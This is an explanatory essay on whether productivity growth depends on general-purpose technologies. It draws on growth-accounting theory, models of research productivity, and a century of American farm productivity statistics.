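# Does sustained productivity growth depend on general-purpose technologies? The evidence from farm mechanization and software

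## What the claim says and how productivity is measured

Productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and other resources. Over long periods, its growth determines how fast living standards can rise. According to *Total Factor Productivity* (Hulten 2001), output per person in the United States rose from about 765 dollars just before the American Revolution to 26,847 dollars in 1997, both in 1992 prices, an average increase of 1.7 percent a year. Economists disagree about what causes this kind of growth. Some attribute it mainly to a few technologies with uses across the economy, such as the steam engine, electricity and software, each of which raises growth for a time.

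Farming is a good test of that view. American farms raised their output per worker more than tenfold over the twentieth century, and total farm output grew as well. Yet farming became a much smaller part of the national economy. In 1900, as Pardey and Alston report in *The Drivers of U.S. Agricultural Productivity Growth*, it employed 37.9 percent of the labor force and produced 15.5 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). By 2017, those shares had fallen to 1.1 percent and 0.9 percent.

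A sector adds to national productivity growth roughly in proportion to its size. If farm productivity grows 4 percent a year, farming adds about 0.6 percentage points to national growth when it makes up 15.5 percent of the economy, but less than 0.04 points when it makes up 0.9 percent. (Workers who leave farms for better-paid jobs also add to national growth, but that is a separate effect.) So better farm machines could not have kept the whole economy growing, however long they kept improving. Other sources of growth had to take over, and the dispute is about whether those were a few very general technologies or many ordinary ones.

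### Two measures of productivity

*Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of methods, gives the official American definitions. Labor productivity is real output divided by hours worked, though many farm series use output per worker instead. It can rise because technology improves, but also because workers become more skilled or each have more equipment, energy or materials to work with. Total factor productivity (TFP), which some sources call multifactor productivity, is output per unit of all measured inputs combined.

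Growth accounting is the method that separates the two. Robert Solow, the economist who gave it its modern form in 1957, began with a production function, $Q = A \times F(K, L)$. Here $Q$ is output, $K$ is capital (machines, buildings, land, software), $L$ is labor, and $A$ is the efficiency with which the economy turns inputs into output. Output can grow because $K$ and $L$ grow or because $A$ does. To tell these apart one needs to know how strongly output responds to each input, which nobody can observe directly. Solow's solution was to assume that each input earns the value of what it adds to production. Its share of total income then measures the response, and TFP growth is whatever remains:

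$$\frac{\Delta TFP}{TFP} \approx \frac{\Delta Q}{Q} - s_K \frac{\Delta K}{K} - s_L \frac{\Delta L}{L}$$

The weights $s_K$ and $s_L$ are the income shares of capital and labor, and they add up to one.

A hypothetical farm shows how much labor productivity and total factor productivity (TFP) can differ. It grows 100 tonnes of grain a year with ten workers, who together cost 60,000 dollars, and with land and equipment that cost 40,000. The owner then rents another 20,000 dollars' worth of machinery, which lets five workers produce the same 100 tonnes. Labor productivity doubles, from 10 tonnes per worker to 20. But the cost of the farm's inputs, at unchanged prices, falls only from 100,000 dollars to 90,000, so TFP, or output per unit of input, rises by 11 percent. (The formula, which is exact only for small changes, gives $0 - 0.4 \times 50 + 0.6 \times 50 = 10$ percent.) The rest of the gain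 per worker comes from capital deepening, since each remaining worker has three times as much land and equipment. If the machinery had cost 30,000 dollars, labor productivity would still have doubled, but TFP would not have risen at all.

*Total factor productivity, 2025* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) breaks down actual growth in the same way. Output of private businesses outside farming grew by 2.6 percent in 2025. Capital grew by 2.7 percent and labor by 1.1 percent, or 1.7 percent combined, and TFP rose by 0.8 percent (the figures are rounded). Output per hour rose by 2.2 percent, of which TFP contributed 0.8 percentage points, extra capital per hour 0.9, and a more experienced and educated workforce 0.4. One year is a poor guide to the long run, though. Solow attributed seven-eighths of American labor productivity growth between 1909 and 1949 to the remainder. In *A Vision of the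 Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2015) count this among the most famous findings in growth economics.

TFP is an imperfect measure of technology. Because it is a remainder, it also includes better management, economies of scale, errors in the data and anything the statisticians left out, which is why the economist Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance". Hulten adds that the method is unreliable where firms have the market power to charge more than their marginal cost, since prices then no longer reliably reflect what each input contributes. TFP also leaves out a good deal of the technology a sector uses. When a manufacturer learns to build a better tractor for the same money, the gain can appear as TFP in the tractor industry and as capital deepening on the farm. Farm TFP alone therefore misses part of what the tractor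 did, while relying only on output per farm worker would credit the tractor with gains that the farmer paid for.

### What makes a technology general-purpose

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg brought the term "general-purpose technology" into growth theory in the early 1990s. A recent short definition comes from Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, who list three criteria:

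- Many sectors adopt the technology.
- It prompts further inventions where people use it: new products, new processes, new ways of organizing a business.
- The core technology keeps improving, which starts the round of adoption and invention again.

Ding and Dafoe (2021) write in *Engines of Power* that economists and economic historians largely agree on three criteria of this sort. *Engines of Power* also distinguishes the range of a technology's users from the variety of its uses. Nearly every industry uses screws, but only to fasten things together, whereas a computer can store records, calculate statistics and play films.

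Steam, electricity and information technology appear on almost every list of general-purpose technologies. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) also names the factory system, chemical engineering, semiconductors and the internet. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, include the printing press and the three-masted sailing ship. They defend a broad list with six criteria instead of three, and one added criterion is that the technology has no close substitutes. The claim that growth depends on these technologies is strong if only three have qualified since the Industrial Revolution, but weaker if every period has a handful, because any growth could then be credited to one of them.

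Bekar and colleagues also define these technologies by their technical character, not by their effect on the economy. That seems right, since a definition that required a large rise in productivity would make the claim true by wording alone. But they quote an objection from the economic historian Alexander Field, who points out that a single-purpose invention such as the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fiber from seed, can raise productivity a lot, while something with as many uses as the felt-tipped pen hardly raises it at all. Bekar and colleagues have a good answer on the pen, which has many close substitutes. On the cotton gin, they agree that other technologies may have some of the same effects as general-purpose ones. This concession is important because if special-purpose machines can also raise productivity a lot, only measurement can show whether growth depends on general-purpose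 technologies. Farm machinery might be a similar case to the cotton gin, on a much larger scale.

Software is a candidate because it appears to meet all three criteria. Businesses of every kind use it, it keeps improving along with the computers it runs on, and firms that adopt it often redesign how they work. Bekar and colleagues judge that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, with no obvious date for the change. Vernon disputes software's status as a general-purpose technology, arguing in *Software's Impact on Productivity* that it is mostly a management technology, slow and difficult to copy from one firm to another.

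### A higher level or faster growth

An invention can permanently raise the level of productivity while raising its growth rate only temporarily. Suppose output per hour in an economy grows by 1 percent a year, and someone invents a machine that makes work 20 percent more productive. If the machine takes ten years to reach everyone who can use it, growth averages about 2.9 percent a year over that decade and then returns to 1 percent. Productivity stays 20 percent above its old path. Economists call this a level effect. A lasting growth effect would permanently change the growth rate itself, say from 1 percent to 2 percent.

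| Year | No new invention | Level effect (20 percent, spread over ten years) | Lasting growth effect (2 percent a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 110 | 133 | 122 |
| 20 | 122 | 146 | 149 |
| 30 | 135 | 162 | 181 |
| 50 | 164 | 197 | 269 |

The one-off machine looks like the better invention after ten years, and the two columns are nearly level after twenty. The other invention pulls ahead only later. A decade or two of fast growth is therefore weak evidence of lasting change, which is a problem for this debate because the most recent technologies are only a few decades old.

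According to Baily and colleagues, ordinary inventions lift growth while adoption spreads, but the effect fades once the market is saturated. General-purpose technologies, in their account, have longer-lasting effects because each improvement in the core technology leads to new inventions around it. They say the same of a related class, "inventions in the method of invention", which make research cheaper.

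In *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), a paper for the Economic Innovation Group, University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson estimates that past booms from general-purpose technologies added roughly 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two. Compounded, that leaves productivity about 10 to 35 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. These gains are large, but they are closer to the middle column of the table than to the right-hand one. On Syverson's numbers, even electricity or the computer produced only a level effect, though a very large one, and growth over centuries would need one such technology after another.

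### The claim in three parts

What people assert when they say that growth depends on general-purpose technologies is really three things:

1. Sustained productivity growth is hard to achieve, because the effect of any one improvement on growth fades.
2. Growth comes in waves, and general-purpose technologies set them off.
3. Digital technology, software above all, is a wave of this kind.

Any of these could be true without the others. Growth might be hard to sustain and still come from thousands of small sources. Steam and electricity might have driven growth in their day even if software has a smaller effect.

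Historical research supports the idea that productivity grows in waves. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe long, recurring swings in TFP growth and attribute a marked acceleration in American manufacturing after the First World War to factories organized around electric power. Robert Gordon saw "one big wave" between 1891 and 1972. In Bakker and colleagues' summary, he attributed it to four clusters of technology: electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals and pharmaceuticals, and entertainment, communication and information. An eighty-year wave with four sources does not fit the simple picture of one technology producing one surge.

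Not everyone who believes in general-purpose technologies thinks that they make growth come in waves. Bekar and colleagues point out that only the early formal models made a slowdown or a surge inevitable. In later models, a new technology can sustain growth without a visible slowdown or surge. This makes the theory consistent with periods of smooth growth, but it also means that a surge after a new technology is no longer good evidence for the theory.

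The main rival view is that growth is the sum of many separate innovations. Arnold Harberger set it out in a 1998 address to the American Economic Association, using yeast and mushrooms to illustrate two kinds of growth. Yeast makes a whole loaf rise evenly, and growth would be similarly even across industries if it had one common source, such as a general-purpose technology that spills over into all of them. Mushrooms appear in scattered places without warning. Harberger thought growth resembled mushrooms because it came from "1001 different causes", with cars and tires prominent in the 1920s, refrigerators in the 1930s and pharmaceuticals in the 1940s.

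Harberger's test was a diagram that ranks industries from the fastest TFP growth to the slowest and adds up their contributions. If the line climbs almost straight, all industries share in the growth, which is the yeast pattern. If it rises steeply and later falls, a few industries account for most of the growth while TFP declines in others, which is the mushroom pattern. The American figures for 1948 to 1985 followed the mushroom pattern. Bakker and colleagues explain why the diagram alone cannot show whether growth came from a general-purpose technology. Many unrelated improvements may happen everywhere at once and produce the yeast pattern. A true general-purpose technology can also produce the mushroom pattern, for example if the TFP gains from computers are concentrated in the small industry that makes them and other industries benefit by buying more computers. The same technology would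 produce a pattern much closer to yeast in labor productivity.

### What farming could show

The farm record is long enough to help show whether productivity growth is hard to sustain. If farm productivity sped up while machines replaced horses and hired hands, then slowed once the replacement was complete, that pattern would fit a level effect. If it kept growing for generations afterward, a single sector can evidently renew its own growth, and the question is how it does so. But *Innovation, Growth and Structural Change in American Agriculture* (Alston and Pardey 2020) describes waves of mechanical, biological, chemical and information technologies, so a long run of growth on farms would not by itself show that the gains from mechanization lasted.

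Whether farm mechanization shows that productivity growth depends on general-purpose technologies depends on which machines produced the gain. A reaper cuts grain and has no use outside farming. If inventions like that produced most of the gain, farming is a large and well-documented case of growth without a general-purpose technology, which supports Harberger's view. The tractor is harder to classify because it is a farm machine powered by an internal combustion engine, which both Gordon and Syverson count among the technologies that transformed the whole economy. Two readers could draw opposite conclusions from the same statistics, depending on whether they classify the tractor as farm machinery or as a use of the engine. It helps somewhat to know whether productivity rose when and where tractors arrived, and how much of the rise would have happened without them.

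Farm mechanization provides a benchmark for software's productivity gains, though it has no direct bearing on whether software is a general-purpose technology. If special-purpose machines raised output per worker in farming faster and for longer than software has in the sectors that use it most, then software's wider use has to make up the difference. Whether it does depends on how much each of its many users gains.

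## Theories of growth with and without general-purpose technologies

Economists have formal models for both sides of this dispute. In some, a general-purpose technology keeps creating opportunities for invention in other industries, and growth follows its arrival and spread. In others, growth depends on how much research people do, and no class of invention has a special role.

### One technology, many users

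The model that started the first family comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General-Purpose Technologies: Engines of Growth* (1995). An upstream industry makes the general-purpose technology, say an engine, and chooses its quality, $z$. Many downstream industries buy the engine and build it into their own products, such as pumps, ships or tractors. Each downstream industry $a$ chooses how far to develop its own technology, $T_a$, at a cost of $C_a(T_a)$. Its profit is

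$$\Pi_a(z, T_a) - C_a(T_a)$$

where $\Pi_a$ is what the industry earns after paying for its engines. The central assumption is that

$$\frac{\partial^2 \Pi_a}{\partial z \, \partial T_a} > 0$$

In words, a better engine raises the return to improving the tractor. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call this "innovational complementarity".

Improvements in the engine and in the products that use it reinforce each other. When the engine improves, the makers of tractors and pumps find it more worthwhile to redesign their products. Better products increase engine sales, so the engine maker can spread the cost of its next improvement over more units, and it improves the engine again. If each improvement costs more than the last, the two sides reach a point where neither gains from inventing more, and growth from this source ends.

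Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that engine makers and their customers will both invent "too little, too late" if they deal with each other only through ordinary sales. To see why, suppose a better engine costs its maker 60 to develop, and each customer industry must spend 6 to redesign its product around it. To a customer, the new engine alone is worth 2, a redesign alone 2, and the two together 16. The engine maker sets a price that captures half of each customer's gain.

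With seven customers, the project would produce gains of 112 at a total cost of 102, so it is worth doing. But the engine maker would collect only 56 against its cost of 60, so it does not invest. An eighth customer would raise the engine maker's income to 64 and make the engine profitable. The economy as a whole would then gain 20, of which the eighth customer would receive only 2. Industries ignore this benefit to everyone else when they decide whether to invest.

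Expectations can also block the project. Even with ten customers, an engine maker who thinks nobody will redesign expects to earn only 10 and so keeps making the old engine. Customers who expect the old engine have no reason to redesign. A large buyer could break the deadlock by committing in advance.

The example also shows why it helps to have many users. A machine that only farmers buy can start the same loop between its maker and its users, but a smaller market has to pay for each improvement. So the model gives a reason to expect more from broad technologies than from narrow ones. It does not rule out growth from many narrow technologies, each with its own loop.

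### Why output might stall first

Helpman and Trajtenberg (1998), in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, extended the idea to a whole economy and added time. In their model, a new general-purpose technology is useless until people have invented components that work with it, and components for the old technology do not fit. In a simple case of the model, output is

$$Q = \lambda^i \, n_i \, X$$

Here $i$ numbers the generations of technology, $\lambda$ is how many times better each generation is than the one before, $n_i$ is the number of kinds of component for generation $i$, and $X$ is the total quantity of components that workers make.

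Suppose $\lambda$ is 1.5 and the old technology has 90 kinds of component. The new technology becomes better once it has 60 kinds, since 1.5 × 60 = 90. Until then it adds nothing to output, but developing its components takes workers away from production, so output falls. In the second phase, producers switch to the new technology and output rises as more components are developed. When the new technology has 90 kinds, output is 50 percent higher than at the same point in the previous cycle. Then another technology appears and the cycle starts again.

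Over many cycles, growth averages $\ln \lambda / D$ a year, where $D$ is the number of years between arrivals. If $\lambda$ is 1.5 and a new technology arrives every 40 years, average growth is about 1 percent a year. Helpman and Trajtenberg thought that the productivity record of electrification, and perhaps of computers, might fit the two-phase pattern, but this has to be tested against historical evidence.

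The waves follow from the model's assumptions. New general-purpose technologies arrive from outside the model at regular intervals, and between arrivals fewer and fewer new components are invented because each additional one earns less. If no new technology arrived, growth would stop. The model therefore shows that growth could come in waves, but the dependence of growth on general-purpose technologies is an assumption of the model, not a result.

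The single large stall also depends on all industries switching at once. In their follow-up, *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Helpman and Trajtenberg let industries adopt the technology one after another. Each adoption then brings a two-phase cycle, and the series ends in a spell of sustained growth. A historian of such an economy might find several small dips and no obvious trough. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that the statistics miss much of the early investment in a new technology, so a measured stall could also be partly a measurement error.

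### Growth from research effort alone

Around 1990, several economists built models in which growth comes from research and a constant number of researchers produces a constant percentage rate of growth. In these models, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the number of researchers had risen enormously while the growth rate had not. He called the assumption that the two are proportional "obviously false" and proposed a revised model, called semi-endogenous growth.

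The repaired model rests on an idea production function, an equation for how research turns into productivity:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha \, S \, A^{-\beta}$$

$A$ is the level of productivity and $\dot{A}$ is its increase per year, so the left side is the growth rate. $S$ is research effort, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The term $\alpha A^{-\beta}$ is research productivity, the growth that each researcher produces. If $\beta$ is zero, research productivity never changes, and the equation is the one Jones objected to. If $\beta$ is positive, research productivity falls as $A$ rises, perhaps because people make the easiest discoveries first. (It could in principle be negative, if each discovery made the next one easier.)

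The long-run growth rate takes one more step. For growth to hold steady, the right side of the equation must stay constant, so $S$ has to grow exactly fast enough to offset the fall in $A^{-\beta}$. This means that the growth rate of $S$ must equal $\beta$ times the growth rate of $A$, or

$$g_A = \frac{g_S}{\beta}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 2 and research effort grows by 4 percent a year. Productivity then grows by 2 percent a year as long as effort keeps growing at that rate. If research effort instead stayed at its current level, productivity growth would fall to 1 percent after 25 years and to 0.5 percent after 75. Productivity would still rise, but it would take 75 years to double instead of 35. A one-time doubling of effort, on top of its usual growth, would raise productivity growth to 4 percent at first. The extra growth would then fade, leaving productivity about 41 percent above its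 old path, which is a level effect.

Growth in this model is "semi-endogenous" because it is only partly determined within the economy. It comes from research that people choose to do, but the share of workers who do research cannot rise forever. In the long run, research effort can grow only as fast as the population, and the model takes population growth as given.

General-purpose technologies do not appear in Jones's model, where a better reaper and the transistor both add to $A$. The model is compatible with their existence, and even with their having been very important, but steady growth in the model does not require them.

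### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) later examined how research productivity had changed in several fields with a clear measure of progress. They measured it by dividing the yearly percentage gain by the "effective number of researchers", which is research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers. If $\beta$ were zero, this ratio would stay constant.

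Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Maintaining that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The table gives this and other results from their work. The crop figures include research on protecting and maintaining yields as well as on raising them.

| Measure of progress | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Implied $\beta$ |
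|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 4.5 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −4.4% | 3.8 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −3.3% | 3.7 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | −0.9 |
| U.S. farm TFP | 1970–2007 | −3.7% | 2.2 |
| U.S. economy-wide TFP | 1930–2015 | −5.1% | 3.1 |

The productivity of farm research falls 3.7 percent a year, so it halves about every 19 years. Cotton is an exception, though its research productivity also falls when research is counted more narrowly. In a follow-up cited by the blog Nintil, Boeing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States and also found a decline.

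As the last column shows, research productivity fell faster for chips than for farming as a whole only because chips improved so quickly. Each doubling of chip density lowered research productivity by about 13 percent, while a doubling of farm TFP, at a $\beta$ of 2.2, would lower it by about 78 percent. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because a doubling of chip density is worth less than a doubling of TFP. Still, the contrast fits one of the criteria for a general-purpose technology, that the core technology keeps improving. In Jones's framework, an unusually low $\beta$ may set such technologies apart.

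### The objection from farm research

Much of this evidence comes from farming, and two agricultural economists think it is misread. In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, Alston and Pardey (2022) dispute that the ratio of productivity growth to research effort measures how productive researchers are. They accept that research effort has risen far more than productivity growth. Using different data, they found that the economy-wide ratio fell 38-fold between 1935 and 2005, close to the 42-fold fall that Bloom and colleagues report between the 1930s and the 2000s.

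Alston and Pardey's complaint is partly about timing. Dividing this year's growth by this year's research effort makes sense only if research raises productivity almost immediately. A new crop variety takes years to breed and more years to spread. In the two standard models of farm research, the effects last 35 and 50 years, rising to a peak and then fading. *Is technological progress in US agriculture slowing?*, an OECD essay, puts the peak at around 20 years. For their farm TFP figures, Bloom and colleagues compared research with growth over the following five years, a period that Alston and Pardey consider far too short.

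The other part concerns knowledge that stops being useful. Pests evolve until they can attack a resistant variety, climates shift, and newer methods replace older ones. Some research therefore only keeps yields from falling. Alston and Pardey describe the usual alternative, in which productivity depends on a stock of knowledge that research builds up and obsolescence wears down:

$$TFP_t = b_0 K_t^{\,b_1} \qquad K_t = (1-\delta)K_{t-1} + R_{t-g}$$

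$K$ is the stock of useful knowledge, $R$ is research spending, $g$ is the delay before research has an effect, and $\delta$ is the share of knowledge that becomes useless each year. Economists use this simple version for industry, while the farm models let the effect of research rise before it fades.

A hypothetical case shows how this can look like a shortage of ideas. If 5 percent of useful knowledge becomes obsolete each year, research worth 5 keeps a stock of 100 level, and research worth 7 makes it grow by 2 percent. Once the stock doubles to 200, the same 2 percent growth takes research worth 14. The ratio of growth to research has halved, even though each unit of research adds as much knowledge as before.

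This is a good objection to the word "ideas", but a weaker one to the theory of growth. In Alston and Pardey's model, constant research spending eventually produces no growth because all of it goes into maintenance, a result they call "potentially surprising". If research spending grows at a steady rate, knowledge grows at the same rate and TFP grows at $b_1$ times that rate. This is Jones's rule with $1/b_1$ in place of $\beta$. So the two camps agree that lasting growth requires ever more research.

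Alston and Pardey also counted new wheat varieties. American farmers planted 33 named varieties in 1919 and 186 in 2019. About four new ones entered use each year in the 1920s and about 70 by the mid-2010s, while the number of wheat-breeding scientists stayed near 200 from 1970 onward. Relative to the stock of past research, the flow of new varieties declined until the early 1990s, leveled off, and rose after 2000. By this count, wheat breeders have become more productive.

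But new varieties can differ in how much they raise yields. Wheat yields grew by a roughly constant number of bushels a year, so their percentage growth slowed even as new varieties multiplied. Either each variety now adds less than it used to, or more of them serve to protect existing yields from pests and disease. We can't tell which from the number of varieties alone. Patent counts have a similar problem. A study of 45 years of American corporate patents, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026), found that patents per unit of research have been rising, but a patent can cover a large advance or a trivial one.

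Alston and Pardey's remaining evidence is a review by Rao and colleagues (2019) of 492 studies with 3,426 estimates of the rate of return to agricultural research, which concluded that recent returns "appear as high as ever". This is strong evidence that farm research is still worth paying for, but weaker evidence about research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it, because the value of a 1 percent improvement depends on the size of the sector. A 1 percent gain is worth 1 billion dollars when output is 100 billion and 3 billion when output is 300 billion. If the gain also takes three times as much research to achieve, the rate of return has not changed, although research productivity has fallen by two-thirds.

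Some of the disagreement is about which benchmark to use. American corn yields rose by about 38.5 bushels an acre every 20 years between 1970 and 2021, according to the OECD essay. That is a gain of 48 percent from a starting yield of 80 bushels, but only 28 percent from 140. A short comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why a constant percentage should be the standard. Bloom and colleagues concede that a title about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve would have been more accurate, and Alston and Pardey say they would have objected much less to that. The percentage is the right standard for the question of sustained growth, since that is how economists measure growth.

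### More research or new technologies?

In Jones's equation, sustained productivity growth requires growth in research effort, of whatever kind, so falling research productivity does not imply that only another technology on the scale of electricity can sustain growth. With the economy-wide $\beta$ of 3.1, keeping TFP growth at 1 percent a year would take 3.1 percent more research effort every year, which means doubling it about every 22 years.

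If effort means people, this is possible for a long time but not indefinitely. Research effort grew much faster than the population in the twentieth century because a rising share of workers did research. If it grew only as fast as the population, at 0.5 percent a year, TFP growth would settle at about 0.16 percent a year. Effort could also grow without more people if machines did part of the research. Aghion, Jones and Jones model AI doing this in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* and conclude that research tasks that are essential but hard to improve could still prevent explosive growth.

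A general-purpose technology could raise $\alpha$ or lower $\beta$ in Jones's equation. A new research tool that doubled what every scientist achieves would double $\alpha$. At a $\beta$ of 3.1, this would eventually leave TFP about 25 percent higher than otherwise, which is a large gain, but it would not permanently raise growth. Only a lower $\beta$ would do that for a given increase in research effort. A stream of new fields with plenty of easy discoveries might lower $\beta$ for the economy as a whole, even if returns fell within each field.

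The economy-wide figures give some evidence on this because they include any contribution from new fields and tools. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research productivity fell about 42-fold by Bloom and colleagues' measure, even though computers spread during those decades. So general-purpose technologies have not kept research productivity from falling. It might have fallen further without them, but nobody can observe that. The need for new fields also doesn't establish how broad each one has to be. Many modest fields could have the same effect, as Harberger's view of growth would suggest.

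Farm research draws heavily on work done elsewhere. According to the OECD essay, Clancy and colleagues (2021) traced the citations and new technical terms in patents for farm technology and found that, in most cases, the majority of the ideas came from outside agriculture. This weakens any test that compares farm productivity only with farm research, because such a test leaves out much of the relevant research. The finding is also consistent with farm inventors adapting general-purpose technologies, though an idea from outside farming might instead come from a narrow branch of chemistry.

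### What the theories predict for farming

Mechanization has a simple model of its own, which Aghion and colleagues take from the economist Joseph Zeira. Production consists of many tasks, and machines take over a growing share of them, $m$. In the long run, output per worker grows at

$$g_y = \frac{g}{1-m}$$

where $g$ is the growth rate of general efficiency. If $g$ is 1 percent, raising the automated share from 0.3 to 0.5 lifts growth from about 1.4 to 2 percent, because higher output pays for more machines. But if $g$ is zero, long-run growth is zero however many tasks machines perform. In this model, replacing workers with machines amplifies growth that has another source. Aghion and colleagues note that the model's strong prediction, growth that speeds up as automation spreads, does not match the steady growth of the twentieth century.

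The theories differ in when they would expect farm productivity to speed up and slow down.

| Theory | Farm productivity speeds up | Farm productivity slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Bresnahan and Trajtenberg | When engines become good enough for others to design farm machines around them | When neither engines nor farm machines repay further improvement |
| Helpman and Trajtenberg | After a costly period of preparation | When inventions that use the technology run down, until the next one arrives |
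| Jones | When research effort grows faster | When growth in research effort slows, whatever machines farmers use |
| Alston and Pardey | Years or decades after research spending grows faster | Years or decades after research spending stalls |

Any of these theories could fit a surge in productivity growth followed by a slowdown. American farming had one about 20 years after industry did. In *Unpacking the Agricultural Black Box*, Pardey and Alston (2024) consider three related explanations: the path of past research, a great cluster of inventions, and a one-time move of people off farms into other work. The cluster of inventions is closest to the general-purpose view, and the path of research is closest to Jones's theory. Because the move off farms can happen only once, under any of the theories it would raise the level of productivity without permanently raising its growth rate.

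The timing of the slowdown is a sharper test of whether stagnant research spending explains it. The OECD essay reports that farm research spending stagnated from about 1980. With a lag of 20 years, productivity growth should have weakened from about 2000, as it did in the Department of Agriculture's figures. But in the series that Pardey and Alston's research group compiled, the slowdown begins in the 1990s, too early for stagnant research spending to be the whole explanation.

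## A century of farm productivity statistics

Two groups of economists keep long productivity series for American farming. The series from a research center at the University of Minnesota covers 1910 to 2007, and the one from the Economic Research Service of the U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA) covers 1948 to 2023, as of its June 2026 update. The groups measure much the same thing, but for years they disagreed over whether farm productivity growth had slowed.

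### How the series work

Farms sell corn, milk and apples, and they use labor, tractors and fertilizer. Adding these up by weight would make no sense, so both groups combine them by value. The USDA formula for TFP growth from one year to the next is

$$\ln\frac{TFP_t}{TFP_{t-1}} = \sum_i \bar{R}_i \ln\frac{Y_{i,t}}{Y_{i,t-1}} - \sum_j \bar{W}_j \ln\frac{X_{j,t}}{X_{j,t-1}}$$

$Y_i$ is the quantity of product $i$, and $\bar{R}_i$ is its share of farm revenue. $X_j$ is the quantity of input $j$, and $\bar{W}_j$ is its share of farm costs. The bars mark averages over the two years. This is Solow's method with many products instead of one. The inputs include goods that farms buy from other industries, such as fuel and fertilizer.

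The Minnesota group uses a similar formula on finer data. It has prices and quantities for 132 kinds of inputs and outputs in each of 48 states for every year from 1949 to 2007 (Alston, Andersen and Pardey 2016, *The Rise and Fall of U.S. Farm Productivity Growth, 1910-2007*). Data this detailed don't exist for earlier years, so the group extended its national series back to 1910 using year-to-year changes in older USDA statistics.

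Both groups adjust inputs for quality. *Measurement of Output, Inputs, and Total Factor Productivity in U.S. Agricultural Productivity Accounts* (Wang, Nehring and colleagues, 2024) describes how USDA does it. For labor, USDA sorts hours of work into 192 groups by gender, age, education and type of employment, and gives more weight to hours that earn more. Suppose farms use 100 hours of work at 10 dollars an hour and 100 hours at 20 dollars, then switch to 50 and 150. Total hours have not changed, but the formula counts about 15 percent more labor. For pesticides, USDA estimates how much of the price reflects properties such as potency and toxicity. Measured pesticide use in 2019 was 8 times its 1948 level without this adjustment and 15 times with it.

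These adjustments shift gains from TFP to the inputs. A better-educated farmer or a tractor with more horsepower counts as more input, so TFP includes only the output growth that the increase in inputs doesn't explain. The labor adjustment also assumes that pay reasonably reflects what workers produce.

### From 1910 to 2007

Pardey and Alston report in *Unpacking the Agricultural Black Box* that, in the Minnesota series, farms produced 4.6 times as much in 2007 as in 1910. Total inputs grew by only 0.16 percent a year, or about 17 percent in all, because farms used much less labor while they added machinery and materials. Nearly all of the growth in output therefore came from TFP, which grew by 1.42 percent a year. Output per unit of labor rose by a factor of 16.7, and output per unit of land by a factor of 3.8.

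The growth was far from steady. The last row of the table is the difference between the two rows above it, because output per worker equals output per acre times acres per worker.

| Growth per year, percent | 1910–1950 | 1950–1990 | 1990–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | 0.83 | 2.12 | 1.16 |
| Output per unit of labor | 2.16 | 4.07 | 1.90 |
| Output per unit of land | 0.62 | 1.92 | 1.88 |
| Land per unit of labor | 1.54 | 2.15 | 0.02 |

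Land per unit of labor is a rough measure of mechanization, since machines let one person work more acres, while better seed and fertilizer mostly raise output per acre. The separation is imperfect because tractors also freed land that had grown feed for horses, and herbicides save labor. By this measure, the gain from mechanization was large for eighty years and then stopped, as one would expect if mechanization raised the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate. Output per acre kept growing at almost the same rate as before.

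The surge also raised the level of TFP. If TFP had grown by 1.16 percent a year from 1950 to 1990 instead of 2.12 percent, it would have been about a third lower in 1990. Growth after 1990 was still faster than before 1950, so farm productivity kept rising after machines had replaced most farm workers.

The figures before 1950 are the weakest part of this record because they lack the state data and much of the quality adjustment. Pardey and Alston checked them against a series built on the economist John Kendrick's historical estimates. In that series, TFP grew 0.77 percent a year from 1910 to 1950, close to the original 0.83 percent.

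### From 1948 to 2023

The USDA figures come from the Economic Research Service's *Agricultural Productivity in the United States*. Each period in the table runs from one business-cycle peak to the next, except the last, which ends where the data end.

| Growth per year, percent | Output | All inputs | Labor | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–1953 | 0.76 | 0.74 | −3.29 | 0.02 |
| 1953–1957 | 0.75 | −0.03 | −4.47 | 0.79 |
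| 1957–1960 | 4.08 | 0.39 | −3.67 | 3.67 |
| 1960–1969 | 1.73 | 0.05 | −3.37 | 1.68 |
| 1969–1973 | 2.42 | 0.22 | −1.82 | 2.20 |
| 1973–1979 | 2.45 | 1.96 | −1.06 | 0.48 |
| 1979–1981 | 2.63 | −1.66 | −1.38 | 4.36 |
| 1981–1990 | 0.74 | −1.45 | −2.75 | 2.23 |
| 1990–2000 | 1.88 | 0.40 | −1.03 | 1.47 |
| 2000–2007 | 0.72 | 0.38 | −1.46 | 0.34 |
| 2007–2019 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 1.46 | 0.51 |
| 2019–2023 | 3.33 | 0.14 | −2.11 | 3.19 |
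| **1948–2023** | **1.52** | **0.12** | **−1.73** | **1.40** |

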